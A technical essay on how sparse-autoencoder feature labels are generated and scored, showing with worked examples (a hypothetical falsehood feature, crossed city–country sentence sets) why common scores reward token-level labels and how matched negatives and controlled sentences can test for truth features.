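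Giving the explainer different evidence may work better than prompting it to reason more. EleutherAI describes a feature that was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks, with no visible pattern in the preceding tokens. The explainer couldn't label this feature well until it also received the words that the feature makes the model more likely to produce next, such as "her", "she" and "herself". It then revised the label to mention female pronouns. Such information didn't significantly improve scores across features, but without it, this label would have been a list of function words and punctuation.

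Two prompts from 2026 differ sharply on how much attention the explainer should pay to the active token. Wang and colleagues showed their explainer complete 128-token passages with no tokens marked and told it, "Do not search for a trigger token". It had to treat each passage as a single unit and describe the shared topic, domain, style, intent or discourse function in at most 30 words. This makes sense for their study because they were comparing ordinary SAEs with ones that encode whole stretches of text, which have no active token, and they wanted the same kind of explanation for both.

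With this prompt, an explainer is unlikely to write a token label, even when one would be correct. For a feature that is active on every "wait", it might see passages about queues and hospital appointments and write a label such as "delays in public services". The prompt might not help with the falsehood feature either. The properties it lists don't include truth, and a single false sentence is hard to spot in 128 unmarked tokens, especially when every passage has a different subject. The explainer might well label the feature "factual prose".

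Meng and colleagues wrote their prompts for a different purpose. They needed reliable existing labels to train a model that labels features. They inspected 200 random features from one Gemma 3 dictionary on Neuronpedia and found no coherent pattern in the strongest excerpts for 155 of them. Only 23 of the other 45 had an accurate label. So they had another model, Qwen3-30B, judge each label against up to 12 of the feature's strongest excerpts, and they discarded the labels that did badly.

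This judge was told to assess the "localized property" of the most active token, and to give no credit for merely describing the whole sentence or its broad topic. This restriction is reasonable because a label such as "words in context" fits any excerpt, and twelve excerpts can share a topic even though the feature responds to something else. The prompt also states that later text cannot cause an activation in a causal model.

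The rules leave some room for sentence-level labels, since a pattern may be a relation between the active token and the text before it, as in "full stops after false statements". But to accept this label, the judge would have to check the facts in up to 12 excerpts, each with at most 18 tokens before the full stop, and it is prompted to be conservative when the evidence is ambiguous. It could not check the facts in the ferry example.

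A token label for the same feature might do better. "Sentence endings" would probably fail, because the prompt normally limits such labels to 2 out of 5 for specificity and the first round of filtering requires 3. But "the full stop at the end of a sentence" is more precise, and under the second round's prompt, punctuation can count as excellent evidence if it has the same specific role each time. The strongest activation in every excerpt would be on a full stop, so every excerpt would appear to support the label.

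### Labellers trained on filtered labels

A filter like this also affects any labeller trained on the labels that pass. Meng and colleagues trained their labeller, which works from a feature's direction instead of excerpts, on between 12,000 and 48,000 filtered labels per dictionary in their main experiments. Each label had to score at least 4 out of 5 for both the consistency of the activations and the specificity of the label, and match at least seven in eight of the excerpts in the second round. If few sentence-level labels pass, the labeller has few to learn from. It would then tend to describe a new feature as most of its training labels do, by properties visible at or near the active token.

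The evaluation might not reveal this. Meng and colleagues compared the labeller's output with other labels that had passed the same filter. In the best configuration, the two agreed for between 52% and 81% of features, depending on the test set. The model judging agreement was also told to accept labels that were broader or narrower than the reference, so it would probably accept "full stops" where the reference is "full stops after false statements", even though "full stops" omits the most important condition.

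Meng and colleagues say that agreement doesn't establish that a label is correct, and they warn that their labeller may inherit errors from its training labels. They read 50 of the labels that passed the filter and found them generally consistent with the excerpts, but this cannot show how many good labels the filter removed. To find out, one could take features whose response to sentence-level content has held up in tests, write accurate labels for them by hand, and count how many of these labels the filter keeps.

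## Checking what the label's score rewards

Many labels come with a score, but a label can score 0.95 without being nearly right. The scorer predicts from the label where the feature is active, so the test also needs negatives, meaning text on which the feature is inactive. For the falsehood feature, the label "full stops" is wrong only about full stops that follow true statements. If the negatives contain few of these, the label will still score well.

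### Six kinds of score

The oldest score is simulation, which OpenAI used for its neuron explanations in 2023. The scorer predicts an activation for every token of an excerpt. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $p_t$ and the actual activations $a_t$, where a bar means an average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (p_t - \bar p)(a_t - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t - \bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}}$$

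The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. The negatives are single inactive tokens. Paulo and colleagues say in one place that these tokens usually come from a mix of the strongest excerpts and random ones, and in another that they usually come only from active excerpts.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues introduced several tests that take less. In fuzzing, the scorer sees excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether every marked token fits the label. The negatives are excerpts with the marks on inactive tokens. The paper's description of fuzzing doesn't specify how the researchers picked those tokens, which matters a good deal for token labels. In detection, nothing is marked, and the scorer judges which excerpts contain the feature. The negatives are excerpts where the feature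 is inactive throughout.

Surprisal scoring uses a base language model, one that only continues text. The model computes how probable an excerpt $\mathbf{x}$ is after it has read the label $z$, and again after it has read a dummy label $\tilde z$, "Various unrelated sentences". The difference measures how much the label helped:

$$\log p(\mathbf{x} \mid z) - \log p(\mathbf{x} \mid \tilde z)$$

A good label should help more with active excerpts than with inactive ones. The score is the chance that a random active excerpt gets a higher value than a random inactive one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Embedding scoring uses the same measure but replaces the difference in probability with the similarity between two vectors, which a small model computes from the label and the excerpt.

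Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, proposed several more scores, including purity, which turns the question round. The scorer first rates each excerpt 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses what the label describes, and the researchers drop the 1s as ambiguous. They then rank the remaining excerpts by the feature's activation and check whether those at the top fit the label. Formally, purity is the average precision:

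$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

At each activation threshold $j$, the precision $p_j$ is the share of excerpts above it that fit the label, and the recall $r_j$ is the share of all fitting excerpts that lie above it.

| Score | Works on | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | every token | inactive tokens in active excerpts, sometimes also in random ones |
| Fuzzing | marked tokens | excerpts with marks on inactive tokens |
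| Detection | whole excerpts | random inactive excerpts |
| Surprisal | whole excerpts | inactive excerpts |
| Embedding | whole excerpts | random inactive excerpts |
| Purity | whole excerpts | excerpts that don't fit the label, from all levels of activation |

None of these tests deliberately picks negatives that contain the words in the label.

### Scoring "full stops"

The figures in this example are illustrative, and they assume a scorer that applies the label "full stops" without mistakes.

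The first example uses simulation on one excerpt of 32 tokens, two of which are full stops. The falsehood feature is active on one full stop, but the label predicts activity on both. With activations of 0 or 1, the correlation between predicted and actual activations depends on only four counts: 32 tokens, two predicted active, one actually active, and one both predicted and active.

$$r = \frac{32 \times 1 - 2 \times 1}{\sqrt{2 \times 30 \times 1 \times 31}} \approx 0.70$$

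That score is fairly good for a label that leaves out what distinguishes the active full stops from the inactive ones. It drops if the test includes random excerpts. With five excerpts like this one and five random excerpts that each have two inactive full stops, $r$ over all the tokens is 0.49. In 16,000 tokens of ordinary prose with 1,000 full stops, 50 of them active, it is 0.22. A simulation score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which excerpts were used.

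For fuzzing and detection the arithmetic is simpler. Suppose half the test items are positives. The label gets all of these right, because every active excerpt has a full stop and every correct mark is on one. It gets a negative wrong whenever the negative contains a full stop (in detection) or has the mark on one (in fuzzing). If $q$ is the share of negatives where this happens, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q) = 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}$$

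Fuzzing accuracy is 0.975 if 5% of wrong marks fall on full stops, and detection accuracy is 0.60 if 80% of random excerpts contain a full stop.

Detection is much worse at exposing labels that name rarer words. For example, a feature might be active on "bridge" in "It isn't safe to cross the bridge" but inactive in "It is safe to cross the bridge". An explainer might label it "the word 'bridge'". If the negatives are random excerpts and one in 1,000 contains the word, the label gets almost all of them right, and its detection accuracy rounds to 1.00. If they are replaced with matched negatives, which contain "bridge" but don't activate the feature, the label gets every negative wrong and its accuracy falls to 0.50.

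| Label | Test | Negatives the label gets wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "full stops" | fuzzing | 5% | 0.975 |
| "full stops" | detection, random negatives | 80% | 0.60 |
| "the word 'bridge'" | detection, random negatives | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| "the word 'bridge'" | detection, matched negatives | 100% | 0.50 |

The formula has no term for falsehood or danger, so a token label gets the same score whether the condition it leaves out is trivial or central to what the feature represents.

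Purity behaves strangely here. In Puri and colleagues' experiments, the scorer rated 500 excerpts at a time, 50 from the strongest activations and 450 from lower bands. Suppose the falsehood feature is active only in the 50, and that 80% of the other 450 contain a full stop. The top 50 all fit the label, so precision there is 1. The remaining excerpts tie at zero activation, and once they are included, 410 of the 500 fit, a precision of 0.82. The average precision is

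$$\frac{50}{410} \times 1 + \frac{360}{410} \times 0.82 \approx 0.84$$

If all 450 excerpts contained a full stop, purity would be 1.00, because the label would fit every excerpt. Matched negatives would thus raise the label's purity while lowering its detection accuracy to chance. High purity is therefore close to worthless for a label that names something very common. It is plausible that all 450 would contain a full stop, because the researchers split their text into single sentences, most of which presumably end in one.

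Surprisal and embedding scores depend on more than counting. The label "full stops" would probably do badly on surprisal because a language model expects full stops in any prose, and badly on embedding because excerpts with full stops have no subject in common. Surprisal could in principle reward the right label, since a model that has just read "false statements" should find "Italy" less surprising after "Paris is the capital of". But the method is not very mature. Paulo and colleagues say their set-up could be improved, and surprisal agreed least with their other scores.

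### How the better label can lose

A correct label is usually harder to apply than a token label. To apply the label "full stops after false statements", for example, the scorer has to know which statements are false.

Suppose the scorer is right 80% of the time about whether a statement is true (again an invented figure). On detection, given the correct label, it accepts 80% of the active excerpts. It rejects the 20% of random negatives that have no full stop and 80% of the rest, which makes 84%. The average is 0.82, so the correct label scores above "full stops", at 0.60. On fuzzing, the scorer accepts 80% of the correct marks. It rejects all the wrong marks that aren't on full stops and 80% of the 5% that are, which makes 99%. The average is about 0.90, so the correct label scores below "full stops", at 0.975. Someone who had an explainer write ten candidates and kept the one with the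 best fuzzing score would discard the correct label.

Short excerpts make this worse. In the passage about the last ferry, the 32 tokens before the final full stop don't show whether the statement is false, so even a scorer with perfect general knowledge could only guess.

Researchers also tune whole pipelines by their scores. Puri and colleagues used their framework to refine an explainer prompt, and in the final version they told the explainer to concentrate on the active tokens, "ignoring broader sentence context unless absolutely necessary". For features from a Gemma dictionary of about 16,000, labels from this pipeline averaged 0.69 on purity, against 0.60 for the labels on Neuronpedia. The new pipeline also differed in other ways, such as how the researchers cleaned the text, so the instruction may not have caused the improvement. Even so, the better-scoring pipeline discourages sentence-level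 labels, and no one could have seen from the average scores that this was a problem.

### High on fuzzing, low on detection

Paulo and colleagues warn that token labels can score high on fuzzing. The same labels can score comparatively low on detection, especially if the tokens are common. The researchers recommend using both scores, so that a gap between them shows when a scorer is right for the wrong reason.

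The researchers give a real case from layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B. The label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal or descriptive tone. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing. The feature is active on the verb in "this is technically correct syntax", and the scorer recognised the verb when it was marked. Without the marks, the scorer rejected that excerpt and accepted one that said preventing larger issues "is better in the long run". Linking verbs are so common that the label gave the scorer almost no help in choosing between excerpts. In both active excerpts they quote, the subject of the verb is "this". That might be the missing condition, though two excerpts are too few to tell.

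Another feature's scores suggest that wrong marks in fuzzing tend to fall on unrelated tokens. Its label, which describes web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. Paulo and colleagues explain that simulation requires the scorer to say which parts of an address are active. In fuzzing, the marks are either on an address or on something else that is most likely inactive, so the scorer only has to recognise an address. If wrong marks mostly fall on unrelated tokens, the 5% assumed for full stops is about right, and fuzzing can hardly penalise a token label.

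A large gap is a good reason to suspect that a label leaves out the context. But a label that names a rare word, such as "the word 'bridge'", can leave out the context and still show only a small gap, because it would score close to 1.00 on both tests.

A low excerpt-level score can also be misleading. One feature's label mentions logical operators and conjunctions, including simple addition. Using this label, the scorer correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs and in another about potato bread. The label scored 0.73 under simulation but 0.43 under embedding scoring. The two sentences have no subject in common, so their vectors aren't close to the label's. A low embedding score is expected for a feature that responds to one kind of word, so it isn't evidence against the label.

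Human ratings may favour token labels for the same reason that fuzzing does, so agreement with human judges doesn't settle the matter either. People rated 81 labels against 700 contexts on a four-point scale. Fuzzing matched their ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.59 for detection. But the top rating meant that the label describes the activation of the tokens, so anyone who sees a marked full stop and the label "full stops" should give it a 4.

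### Using negatives that contain the word

Paulo and colleagues recognise the problem with random negatives. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so random inactive excerpts are very diverse and unlikely to contain the token a feature responds to. They therefore cannot be used to tell whether the feature is active on that token in general or only in a particular context. The problem worsens as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

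Matched negatives are easy to collect for most token labels. One can search the text on which the pipeline recorded activations for the label's token and keep excerpts where the feature is inactive throughout. Detection can then be run again with these excerpts in place of the random negatives. The falsehood feature would have plenty, since it is inactive on 950 of every 1,000 full stops. If a search through millions of tokens finds hardly any such excerpts, the feature is active nearly every time the token occurs, and the label is at least not too broad.

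Paulo and colleagues suggest instead using excerpts that activate a similar feature, meaning one whose direction in the model's internal space is close to that of the labelled feature. They cite earlier work in which many labels failed to distinguish a feature from its near neighbours. The five full-stop features in SmolLM2 would be a good place to try this. The scorer could be given excerpts that activate feature 3618 but not 4451 and asked to apply 4451's label, "sentence-final periods, in declarative sentences". If there are many such excerpts, the label should do no better than chance on them.

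However, a similar feature may not involve the same word. A near neighbour of the "bridge" feature might be active on "tunnel" in warnings about tunnels. Using its excerpts as negatives would test whether the label needs to mention bridges, but the label "the word 'bridge'" would pass easily. The negatives have to contain the token to show that a label describes only the token.

Matched negatives from ordinary text are also limited because they differ from the active excerpts in many ways at once. If most warnings about bridges come from news reports, the label "'bridge' in news reports" could score well on these negatives even though the feature responds to the warning. Testing whether the feature responds to the warning or to the news report requires sentences written for that purpose.

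Clarity, another test from Puri and colleagues, catches labels that are too broad and needs no search for negatives. A language model writes new texts that fit the label, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on these with its activations on random natural text. Given the label "full stops", the model would mostly write true sentences, so the falsehood feature would stay inactive and the label would fail.

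In one of their examples, a real feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having some experience under one's belt, but its token label was just "belt". The label scored high on purity because it was close to what the feature responds to, but low on clarity because texts written about belts didn't activate the feature.

This may be common. Neuronpedia's labels averaged 0.43 on clarity for the Gemma dictionary of about 16,000 features and 0.29 for a dictionary of about 65,000, while purity fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. Puri and colleagues think that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder for an explainer to put into words. But clarity can be low for other reasons. For example, a feature that depends on something 60 tokens back would stay inactive on a short invented text even if its label were perfect.

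### Good scores for networks that have learned nothing

If scores mostly reward naming the right token, then labels should score well even for a network that doesn't represent what sentences mean. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested almost exactly this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on the Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies of those models with random numbers in place of the learned weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE and score the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

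In many of the comparisons, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model a new random vector at every position, so that the same word looked different each time it occurred. The labels then scored close to chance. Scoring well therefore required words to look the same from one occurrence to the next, but not a trained model.

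A random network knows no geography, so none of its features can respond to whether Paris is the capital of Italy. It does turn the same token into similar vectors each time, and an SAE can pick those out. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If $s_v$ is the share of the total that falls on token $v$, the spread is the entropy

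$$H = -\sum_v s_v \log s_v$$

which is zero when all the activation is on one token. Features of the random networks tended to have low entropy, and the lower it was, the better their labels scored. In the trained models, some features with high entropy also had good labels, and the researchers take these to be the more complex, meaningful ones. The average score hid this difference. However, like the earlier measure based on 30 tokens, entropy would mistake the falsehood feature for a token detector.

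The explainer gave some features in the random networks labels about meaning, even though the features were clearly token detectors. One feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the explainer described it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. Another was active on "tasks", including the tasks that mitochondria carry out in a cell, and the explainer described it as responsibilities or jobs, often in a professional context.

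Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models, and they don't conclude that features of trained models are no better than this. Their result is about average scores. A high average is no evidence that a dictionary's features track what sentences claim, because a dictionary whose features can't do so may score about the same.

### How much a score changes when the test is repeated

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked whether scores are repeatable at all. They labelled and scored features of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time: the text corpus, the random draw of active excerpts, the explainer, or the wording of the label. For each change, they calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares how much scores differ between features with how much one feature's score varies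 between repetitions:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Values above 0.75 count as good and values below 0.50 as poor.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Draw of excerpts | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
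| Paraphrase of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Fuzzing scores were unreliable in every comparison. The ranking of features changed a lot even when labels were paraphrased without changing their meaning and the test excerpts stayed the same. Detection rankings stayed largely consistent when only the explainer or the wording changed, but not when the excerpts changed. This instability isn't visible in the averages. For Pythia, mean detection scores on the four corpora were all between 0.66 and 0.69, even though individual features changed rank.

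Part of the corpus's effect on scores may be genuine, because some features are specific to one kind of text. But van der Ben and colleagues point out that scores were also unstable between two general web corpora, where this explanation is less convincing. Token labels can also be expected to score differently across corpora because detection accuracy depends on how many negatives contain the token. If 80% of prose excerpts but only 30% of code excerpts had a sentence-ending full stop, the label "full stops" would score 0.60 on prose and 0.85 on code for the same feature.

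These figures probably understate how reliable the scores can be. Detection used at most ten active and ten inactive excerpts per feature. With a true accuracy of 0.75, the standard error on 20 excerpts is about 0.10, which is large compared with the differences between typical features. Paulo and colleagues used 200 excerpts, which lowers it to about 0.03. ICC can also be low because most features have similar scores, so small errors can reorder them. The simulation results from this study are hard to interpret because the printed prompt specifies that the scorer give one number per text, not one per token.

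A small replication posted on a web forum in 2026 tested labels for 40 random features from a large Gemma 3 dictionary. The mean fuzzing and detection scores were both close to chance, far below the medians of about 0.75 that Paulo and colleagues report. The explainer had seen only the five strongest excerpts for each feature, and the test used the next ten, several of which seemed unrelated to the label. With 20 test excerpts per label and 800 in all, bad luck is unlikely to explain such a low average, but a fault in the set-up could. The post is weak evidence about labels in general, but it shows that the same open-source scoring tools can give very different results when different people use them.

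The table suggests that comparing two labels on one fixed set of excerpts is safer than comparing scores from separate tests, because detection was fairly stable as long as the excerpts stayed the same. To choose between "full stops" and "full stops after false statements", one could score both on the same 100 active excerpts and the same 100 matched negatives, then repeat the comparison on newly drawn excerpts. Paulo and colleagues estimate that running detection on 100 excerpts with Llama 3.1 70B costs about 0.6 cents per feature, so the four runs of 200 excerpts each would cost roughly five cents.

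## Building sentence sets that keep the words and change the claim

Ordinary text rarely contains two sentences with the same words but different claims, so a labeller who wants to compare such sentences usually has to write them. The aim is a crossed set, in which the same words recur in different combinations so that no single word predicts the property being tested.

### Before writing any sentences

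A useful set contains sentences on which rival explanations of a feature's activity make different predictions, so it helps to list those explanations first. The imagined falsehood feature is active on the full stop after "Paris is the capital of Italy." and inactive on the one after "Paris is the capital of France." That could be because the first sentence is false, but it could also be because it contains "Italy", pairs a city with the wrong country, or is improbable text. These two sentences can't distinguish between those explanations.

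The next choice is the reading position, usually the full stop. Every change has to come before it, because under causal attention later text can't affect that position.

The sentences should also have the same number of tokens. Inserting "not" makes a sentence one token longer, so a feature that responds to length could seem to respond to negation. Adding a filler word such as "now" to the affirmative version fixes this. Counting words isn't enough, because tokenizers split some names into several tokens. In *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026), Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues checked that every noun they tested was a single token in each model's tokenizer.

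Finally, the labeller should hold out some content and not look at its activations until the hypothesis is fixed. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) illustrates the risk of skipping this step. It searched 16,384 SAE features for ones that distinguished types of philosophical prompt, and it used the same 85 prompts to choose the features and to display them. One feature was active on 9% of the paradoxes and on no other prompts. The paper cautions that a few surface patterns can produce such specificity, and it treats the features only as candidates for further inspection.

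### Eight sentences about two cities

The smallest set that separates truth from the properties most easily confused with it uses two cities, two countries, and either "now" or "not". The last two columns of the table show made-up activations at the full stop for two features, one that responds to true sentences and one that responds to a city paired with its own country.

| Sentence | City and country match | True | Truth feature | Match feature |
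|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is now in France. | yes | yes | 4 | 4 |
| Paris is not in France. | yes | no | 0 | 4 |
| Paris is now in Japan. | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | no | yes | 4 | 0 |
| Tokyo is now in Japan. | yes | yes | 4 | 4 |
| Tokyo is not in Japan. | yes | no | 0 | 4 |
| Tokyo is now in France. | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| Tokyo is not in France. | no | yes | 4 | 0 |

Each of the six varying words occurs in two true sentences and two false ones, so no single word predicts truth. Pairs of these words don't predict it either, because every pair that occurs together, such as "Paris" and "now" or "Paris" and "France", appears in one true sentence and one false one.

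The truth contrast is a feature's average activation on true sentences minus its average on false ones. The match contrast is its average on matching sentences minus its average on mismatched ones. The truth feature has a truth contrast of 4. Its match contrast is 0 because two of the four sentences in each group are true, so both averages are 2. The match feature has a match contrast of 4 and a truth contrast of 0. The falsehood feature, at 4 on false sentences and 0 on true ones, would have a truth contrast of −4.

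With only the four affirmative sentences, a sentence is true exactly when its city and country match, so both features give 4 on both contrasts and the labeller can't tell the features apart.

"Paris is now in France." is slightly odd because it suggests that Paris used to be somewhere else. This oddness affects two true sentences and two false ones, so it shouldn't by itself create a contrast between true and false sentences. It would still be sensible to repeat the test with another filler, such as "indeed".

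### Why the effects of single words cancel

Let $x$ be $+1$ for Paris and $-1$ for Tokyo, let $y$ be $+1$ for France and $-1$ for Japan, and let $p$ be $+1$ for "now" and $-1$ for "not". The city and country match when $xy = +1$, and the sentence is true when $xyp = +1$. The truth contrast is therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{4}\sum xyp \; a(x, y, p)$$

where $a$ is the activation and the sum runs over all eight sentences.

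If each word simply adds a fixed amount to the activation, then

$$a = b + u(x) + v(y) + w(p)$$

Paris and Tokyo each appear twice in the four true sentences and twice in the four false ones, so the city adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(u(+1) + u(-1)\big)$ to both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The country and the choice of "now" or "not" cancel in the same way.

Effects of word pairs cancel too. An extra amount for "Paris" with "now", for example, enters one true sentence and one false one. Only an effect that depends on all three words at once can survive. This is easiest to see by writing the eight activations in the form

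$$a = b_0 + b_1 x + b_2 y + b_3 p + b_4 xy + b_5 xp + b_6 yp + b_7 xyp$$

which can reproduce any eight numbers. The truth contrast is then $2b_7$ and the match contrast is $2b_4$. The truth feature in the table is $2 + 2xyp$, and the match feature is $2 + 2xy$.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) controls for the same problem differently. It reruns published analyses of models' internal states with static embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it occurs, to measure how much of each result was already in the relations between words. In the eight sentences, any linear readout of summed static embeddings has a truth contrast of exactly zero, so the design rules out that explanation in advance.

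### Detectors for one combination of words

The derivation assumes that word effects add up in the activation itself. In an SAE, they could add up in the encoder's raw score, but ReLU then sets negative scores to zero, which breaks the cancellation.

Suppose a feature's raw score gains 4 for each of the words "Paris", "now" and "France", and the encoder subtracts 8. The score is 4 for "Paris is now in France." and zero or less for the other seven sentences. After ReLU, the feature is active on only that sentence, so its average activation is 1 on true sentences and 0 on false ones. Its truth contrast is 1, although it only detects three words occurring together.

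A lower threshold is even more misleading. If the encoder subtracts 4 instead of 8, the feature activates at 8 on the same sentence and at 4 on the three sentences that contain exactly two of its words. All three happen to be false. The truth contrast is now 2 − 3 = −1, and a labeller looking for a falsehood feature would see this one activate on three of the four false sentences.

A non-zero average is therefore not enough. **A truth feature has to be active on all four true sentences and clearly less active, or inactive, on all four false ones.** A sum of word effects followed by a threshold cannot be active on all the true sentences and inactive on all the false ones. Its raw score would have to be above the threshold on every true sentence and at or below it on every false one, so the average raw score would be higher for the true sentences. But the previous derivation shows that the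 two averages are equal. The same argument works if the sum includes effects of word pairs.

The labeller can also calculate the truth contrast from the raw scores, and it is exactly zero for both of these detectors. In a real model this is only a partial check, because earlier layers may have combined the words before the SAE receives the vector at the full stop.

Some features do detect combinations of words. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on what attention layers add to a model's state. They found hundreds of features that are active on a word only if a particular token followed that word earlier in the text. One is active on "black" when "blackboard" has already appeared, which makes "board" a likely next token. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where the pattern was present but the feature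 was inactive, and on inspection "board" was clearly not a suitable continuation in those places. A labeller should run each test sentence separately, because if all eight are in one prompt, the later ones repeat parts of the earlier ones, and features like these may respond to the repetition.

A feature can also pass the test by luck. If its eight activations were all different and in random order, the four true sentences would all rank above the four false ones one time in 70. Passing is fairly good evidence for a feature chosen in advance, but someone who searched 1,000 such features would expect about 14 to pass. A second set, with Cairo and Lima in Egypt and Peru, reduces the chance of passing both to one in 4,900. It also rules out a feature that only detects combinations of the original words.

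### Where these controls came from

Marks and Tegmark built most of their sentence sets from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]." They used cities with more than 500,000 people, leaving out city-states and cities that shared a name with another on the list. Each city appeared in one true and one false statement. They chose countries for the false statements with the same frequencies as in the true ones. Otherwise, a country with many large cities, such as China, would have appeared mostly in true statements, and its name would have predicted truth.

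Other sets covered Spanish vocabulary and comparisons of numbers. A further set joined pairs of city statements with "and". Each half was true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, independently of the other, so the combined statement was true half the time.

Their most important addition was a negated copy of the city set. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two sets. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up. One interpretation they offer is that the model first represents something like "close association", as between Beijing and China, and only later represents truth. Close association is the match feature in the table above.

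Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a model with two directions. Earlier researchers had found that a classifier trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues collected affirmative statements on six topics, including chemical symbols, animals and inventors, and made a negated copy of each set. They then approximated the state $\mathbf{h}$ at the end of each statement as

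$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{m} + \tau\,(\mathbf{t}_G + p\,\mathbf{t}_P)$$

Here $\mathbf{m}$ is the average state for the statement's set, $\tau$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p$ is $+1$ for affirmative sets and $-1$ for negated ones. The direction $\mathbf{t}_G$ represents truth in general, while $\mathbf{t}_P$ represents truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones. In the eight sentences, $\tau p = xyp \cdot p = xy$, so $\mathbf{t}_P$ represents a match between city and country.

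They fitted both directions on all topics but one and tested them on the topic left out. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random true statement lies further along the direction than a random false one. For $\mathbf{t}_G$, it was close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements. For $\mathbf{t}_P$, it was close to 1 on affirmative statements but close to 0 on negated ones, where false statements almost always lay further along the direction than true ones.

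The dominant direction depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, $\mathbf{t}_P$ explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and $\mathbf{t}_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had chosen for a similar model, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers $\mathbf{t}_G$ explained more. So if a feature from an early layer seems to track truth in affirmative sentences, it is more likely to be responding to a match between associated words, unless tests on negated sentences show otherwise.

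These results all concern directions that the researchers fitted to labelled statements, not SAE features. They also suggest that changing only the city is too weak a test of new content. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the states, they could still separate true statements about cities from false ones, but the direction they used did not work on other topics. They take this as a sign of topic-specific features that correlate with truth. Such a feature could pass every set of city sentences, so some held-out sentences should be about other topics, such as animals or chemistry.

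### When true sentences are also more probable

Ravfogel and colleagues warn that truth in natural text correlates with style, topic and how often a statement occurs. Since language models learn to predict text, a feature that seems to track truth could just track how probable the sentence is.

Marks and Tegmark found that truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave the text had a correlation of 0.85 across their city statements and 0.95 across their Spanish vocabulary statements. With "not" added, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. The sign changes because the model still gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Related words seem to raise a sentence's probability in general. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether models give possible events a higher probability than impossible ones, and the models did worse when the impossible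 event involved the more closely related word.

In the eight sentences, probability should mostly follow the match between city and country. A feature for improbable text would be active on the four mismatched sentences, giving it a match contrast of −4 and a truth contrast of 0. These values are approximate because the probabilities also depend on details such as how "now" affects the model's predictions. The labeller can check this by computing the log probability of each sentence and taking the truth contrast of those eight numbers. If it is far from zero, the set needs different words.

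Marks and Tegmark also built a control set from text that makes no factual claim, ending each item in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Probes (simple classifiers of internal states) trained on this set did well on Spanish vocabulary, where truth and probability nearly coincide, and worse than chance on some sets where the two conflict. So the models represent something about truth beyond plausibility. But shifting LLaMA-2-13B's internal states along a direction from the control set moved its answers on false Spanish statements about 70% of the way towards those for true ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the 0.95 correlation between truth and probability in the Spanish set may be responsible, but list the effect as a question they couldn't answer.

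A stricter control uses sentences in which the two properties conflict. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) fits a probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, then tests it on new sentences. If the probe had been detecting probability, it should fail this test. The equivalent for truth is to pair obscure facts with popular misconceptions. This would also help with a limitation that Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed". However, the model may share the misconception, so the labeller should first check how the model answers a direct question about it.

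### Swapping who did what to whom

Many claims differ only in who does something to whom. Dawlah and colleagues give "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model", which anyone monitoring a model would want to tell apart. A plain swap leaves one simple rival, because the two sentences begin with different nouns. Adding the passive versions removes it:

| | Lawyer comes first | Author comes first |
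|---|---|---|
| Lawyer does the saving | The lawyer saved the author. | The author was saved by the lawyer. |
| Author does the saving | The lawyer was saved by the author. | The author saved the lawyer. |

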